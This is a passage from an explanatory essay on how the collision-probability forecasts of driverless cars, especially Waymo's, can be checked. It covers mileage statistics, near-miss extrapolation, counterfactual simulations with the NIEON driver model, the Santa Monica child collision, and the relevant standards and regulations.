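The best-known calculation of this kind concerns deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published it in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is about e<sup>−rm</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when *rm* is about 3, so the distance is three divided by the rate:

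$$m \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

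Driverless cars can now cover distances like these. The mileage that Waymo lists by city adds up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. But the software changes along the way, so it is debatable how many of the early miles are evidence about the current version. The calculation also tests a death rate per mile, which reflects the whole system and its surroundings, rather than any forecast the vehicle makes.

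### When the car prevents the collision

More driving can't solve the problem of checking estimates against prevented crashes. Imagine 1,000 encounters in which the system estimates a 0.30 chance of hitting a pedestrian if the car keeps going. The car brakes every time and hits five pedestrians. This doesn't show that 0.30 was 60 times too high, because the estimate assumed the car wouldn't brake. Without braking, it might have hit 300 pedestrians or only 30, and five collisions after braking are compatible with either. The five collisions do test the system's estimate for the braking trajectory, if the system recorded one.

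A car usually avoids the collisions it predicts in time, so the crashes that remain come disproportionately from forecasts that were too low. Someone who studies only crashes will therefore conclude that the system underestimates danger. Studying only emergency stops creates the opposite bias, making the system seem to exaggerate danger.

Randomising some choices would help. If the planner picks trajectory *a* in encounter *i* with a known probability π<sub>i</sub>, developers can estimate how often *a* would end in a collision over all *n* encounters by giving more weight to the cases in which it was an unlikely pick:

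$$\hat q(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\frac{C_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the trajectory the car drove, and *C*<sub>i</sub> is again 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A developer could reasonably randomise between passing a parked van at 1.4 and at 1.6 metres. But no one should randomise whether to brake for a child, so π<sub>i</sub> is zero for the most dangerous trajectories and there are no outcomes from which to estimate their risk. Developers therefore rely on substitutes that each replace the missing outcome with an assumption.

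### Positions and near misses

The mildest substitute for observing crashes is testing position forecasts, as in the coverage checks described earlier. For example, developers can check how often pedestrians at the kerb enter the lane within two seconds. At a stated probability of 0.01, they need about 2,500 encounters, none of which has to involve a collision. They then have to assume that a model that accurately forecasts people entering the lane is also accurate in the rarer cases where someone enters too late for the car to stop. The car also affects the record, since some pedestrians wait only because it is coming. The system makes no forecasts for people it never detects, so developers also need an independent record of who was there.

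Near misses are closer to the outcome of interest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives a way to extrapolate from them to collisions. Researchers choose a measure such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian, and a threshold such as 1 metre. Let *y* be the amount by which a gap falls short of the threshold. Under fairly general conditions, the shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is strict enough:

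$$P(\text{shortfall}>y)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ describes the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape ξ describes how quickly large shortfalls become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/σ). A collision is a shortfall of the full metre.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters have a gap below 1 metre, and σ is 0.2 metres. The estimated number of collisions depends heavily on ξ:

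| Shape ξ | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 173 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so neighbouring rows fit the data almost equally well. More near misses would narrow the range.

They wouldn't remove the main assumption, which is that collisions are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible when a driver slightly misjudges a gap, but much less so for the Tempe crash, where the software predicted for seconds that the woman would stay out of the way. Thousands of slightly tight passes contain little information about a failure like that. Extrapolation also produces an average rate, so it can show that forecasts are too high or too low overall, but not which ones are wrong.

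### Replays and reconstructed crashes

Developers can also ask what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The simplest way is to run recorded sensor data through new software. The replay is trustworthy until the new software would have moved the car somewhere else. After that, the other road users in the recording are still reacting to the car's original movements.

Waymo faced this problem when its cars still had test drivers, who took over in many of the encounters that mattered most. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company simulated what would have happened in the seconds after a takeover if the driver had left the software in control. If the simulated car's path overlapped with someone else's, the company replaced that person's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions. For example, if the simulated car slowed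 for a pedestrian, the model determined when the driver behind would brake or swerve. In 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, the company counted 47 contacts, of which 18 happened and 29, or more than 60 percent, were simulated.

Such driver models can be badly wrong. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model on 3,279 lane changes that people had made on a busy motorway. Even when fitted to each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7 percent of them. This was one model in one setting, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a good reason to validate a driver model before trusting the collisions it simulates.

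Another approach starts from real crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, SAE, 2026), a Waymo study, used fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers, including sensor noise and delays. In 16 cases the software entered a conflict that it might still escape by braking or steering hard.

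They compared it with a model of an attentive human called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict":

| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance. Scanlon and colleagues add that Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in every simulated event, but this can only be true of the six collisions that NIEON failed to prevent, because NIEON left no injury risk to reduce in the others. The injury figures also come from a risk curve, so errors in the curve carry over to them.

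Every case in the sample began as a crash involving human drivers, so the sample can't include crashes that people almost never have, such as Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup. A larger sample of such cases would have the same bias. Reconstruction is good evidence of whether automated cars avoid familiar crashes, but we can learn little from it about the kinds of error particular to those cars.

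### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

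Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also states that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Nobody can check the 14 mph figure by observation, because it is a simulated outcome for a hypothetical driver.

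The statement doesn't name the model, but *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the figure came from the predecessor of the model Waymo introduced in June, which points to NIEON. As Scanlon and colleagues describe it, NIEON needs three main inputs:

- The response time comes from a statistical fit to human crashes and near-crashes. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete, and a shorter interval gives a faster response.
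- Braking builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², and separate limits apply to swerving.
- The speed and position before the conflict are those of the automated car under test.

The result is sensitive to the assumed response time. If the human and the car both brake at 8.3 m/s², the human hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 only because the human starts braking about a quarter of a second later. A human who responded 0.1 seconds faster than modeled would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who responded 0.1 seconds slower at about 16. NIEON uses a single response time for each scenario, and Waymo gave no range for the 14 mph estimate. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) acknowledges that real conflicts often have no clear moment from which to measure response time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the benchmark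 stricter or more lenient by choosing a different response time.

The comparison overstates how well humans drive in one respect, because it uses NIEON, which Scanlon and colleagues describe as an always-attentive driver that doesn't exist in the human population. A distracted parent on the school run might not have braked at all.

The third input matters more because NIEON uses the car's own approach. The simulated human also arrives at 17 mph, so the comparison can't show whether 17 mph was too fast. Philip Koopman, quoted in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, calls on Waymo to release the video so that others can see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

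A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. It assumes an invented response time of one second, immediate braking at 8.3 m/s², and a child who appears when the car is just far enough away to produce Waymo's 14 mph:

| Approach speed | Attentive human's impact speed |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 11 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops in time |

On these assumptions, driving 3 mph slower helps the human driver more than reacting as the software does. A lower speed would have helped the Waymo car too. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop it in the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, so if the Waymo car had approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. But a slower car would also have arrived later, when she might have been somewhere else.

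It is harder to say whether the car should have been going slower. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably over the limit moments before. This is possible, but the published facts don't establish it, because the car could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s². The NTSB hasn't given the car's speed as it left that zone, confirmed the impact speed or determined a probable cause.

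The car's caution matters as well as whether its speed was legal. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A human who approaches more slowly is the better comparison for judging caution, while Waymo's comparison is a fair test of how quickly the car reacted. Scanlon and colleagues draw the same distinction when they count managing blocked views as conflict avoidance, which NIEON doesn't measure. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) likewise treats being careful, meaning aware of risk in good time, and being competent in an emergency as two requirements for a reference driver. It also warns that too much caution makes a car impractical.

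Waymo's newer model, the Reference Driver, could in principle address this. Waymo (2026) says it can represent how a driver anticipates danger and avoids the conflict altogether. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, the preprint that describes the model, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) compared it with human behaviour in three situations: a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that crosses into the lane, and a car that fails to yield at an intersection. They set the model's parameters by hand for the first two and kept them for the third, which is a reasonable test of whether it generalises. But all three conflicts were between vehicles, and the other vehicle never reacted, so the tests provide no direct evidence of how a careful driver approaches a line of cars from which a child might run.

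The most important forecast in Santa Monica was the chance, before the girl was visible, that someone would step out of the queue. Waymo hasn't published such a forecast. Even if it had been 0.001 and correct, the collision could still have happened. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* counts only one earlier contact between a Waymo car and a child in federal records, and two contacts are far too few to calibrate such forecasts.

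### What fleet crash rates can support

The evidence about overall safety is much better. Waymo estimates that by June 2026 its cars had been in 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have been over the same miles, a 95 percent reduction. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. If that benchmark of 58 is right, the reduction is between 85 and 99 percent after allowing for chance.

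Those are the company's own figures, but independent work reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the same study found an 81 percent lower rate of injury crashes.

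The institute started from 736 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the researchers discarded about a quarter as duplicates, off-road incidents or events that weren't really crashes. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that 64 police-reportable crashes in autonomous mode remained after further exclusions. If the 68 percent reduction is based on those 64 crashes, the range allowing for chance is roughly 59 to 75 percent. Results by city are less certain. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

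Strong evidence that these cars crash less often than people do doesn't show that their collision probabilities are right, because very different forecasts can produce the same crash rate. Suppose two fleets each meet a million pedestrians and hit ten. One computes accurate probabilities and brakes when it should. The other overestimates every probability by a factor of ten but does equally well because its cars have very good brakes and leave a lot of room. If the overestimate were larger for pedestrians than for cyclists, or the reverse, the second fleet's probabilities would be unreliable for choosing between them.

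Errors in rare situations can also go unnoticed in a fleet's overall record. Suppose a choice like the one in the running example comes up once in 10 million miles, and the cyclist's true collision probability is 0.12 rather than the estimated 0.04. The cars would face that choice about 27 times in 271 million miles. With a harm value of 0.50, the error would add about one serious injury, which no one could distinguish from chance.

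Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a system with a good overall record can still have a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass buses that had stopped with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA later opened a query into whether the fix worked, since most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The fault may have been unrelated to collision probabilities, but a low crash rate would not have revealed it.

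Even the overall comparison is difficult for other companies. Axios notes that US rules require reports of incidents, but that most companies don't disclose how far their cars drive. Crash rates can't be calculated without mileage.

### What standards and rules require

The main safety standards require evidence but let developers choose most of the measurements. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers must also define safety performance indicators and monitor them to check whether the argument still holds once the cars are on the road. Calibration could be one of these indicators, and should be if the safety case relies on accurate probabilities. But UL 4600 sets no required calibration score, just as IEEE 2846 sets no values for its assumptions.

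ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a classifier mistakes a pedestrian for something else. Developers have to search for the conditions that trigger such errors, test the system under them, and argue that the remaining risk, including risk from unforeseen situations, meets a criterion they set beforehand. The standard applies to the kind of failure that occurred in Tempe and with the towed pickup, but it doesn't prescribe how to test a collision probability.

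In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft text of a UN regulation on automated driving systems. The regulation combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting after the cars enter service. The standard is a competent and careful human driver. A model like NIEON represents a driver's competence in an emergency but not the care that might have prevented it, so authorities that apply the regulation will face the question from Santa Monica.

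The United States has no comparable approval process. Under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and last amended in June 2025, companies must report certain crashes, and must do so within five days if a pedestrian is involved. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's report on the Santa Monica crash, lists the speed, the severity of the injury, whether the automated system was driving, and a short narrative. If a manufacturer fits a car with an event data recorder, a separate federal rule specifies what it must store, including speed, braking and delta-v. A 2024 amendment lengthens the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20. These data can help to reconstruct an impact and improve injury curves, but they don't include the software's predictions.

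None of these standards and rules appears to require a developer to log the collision probability of each trajectory, or to score those probabilities against what happened. NHTSA came closer in its Santa Monica investigation, when it asked Waymo for video alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users, and for all the metrics Waymo uses to assess prediction performance. The spaces for those answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.
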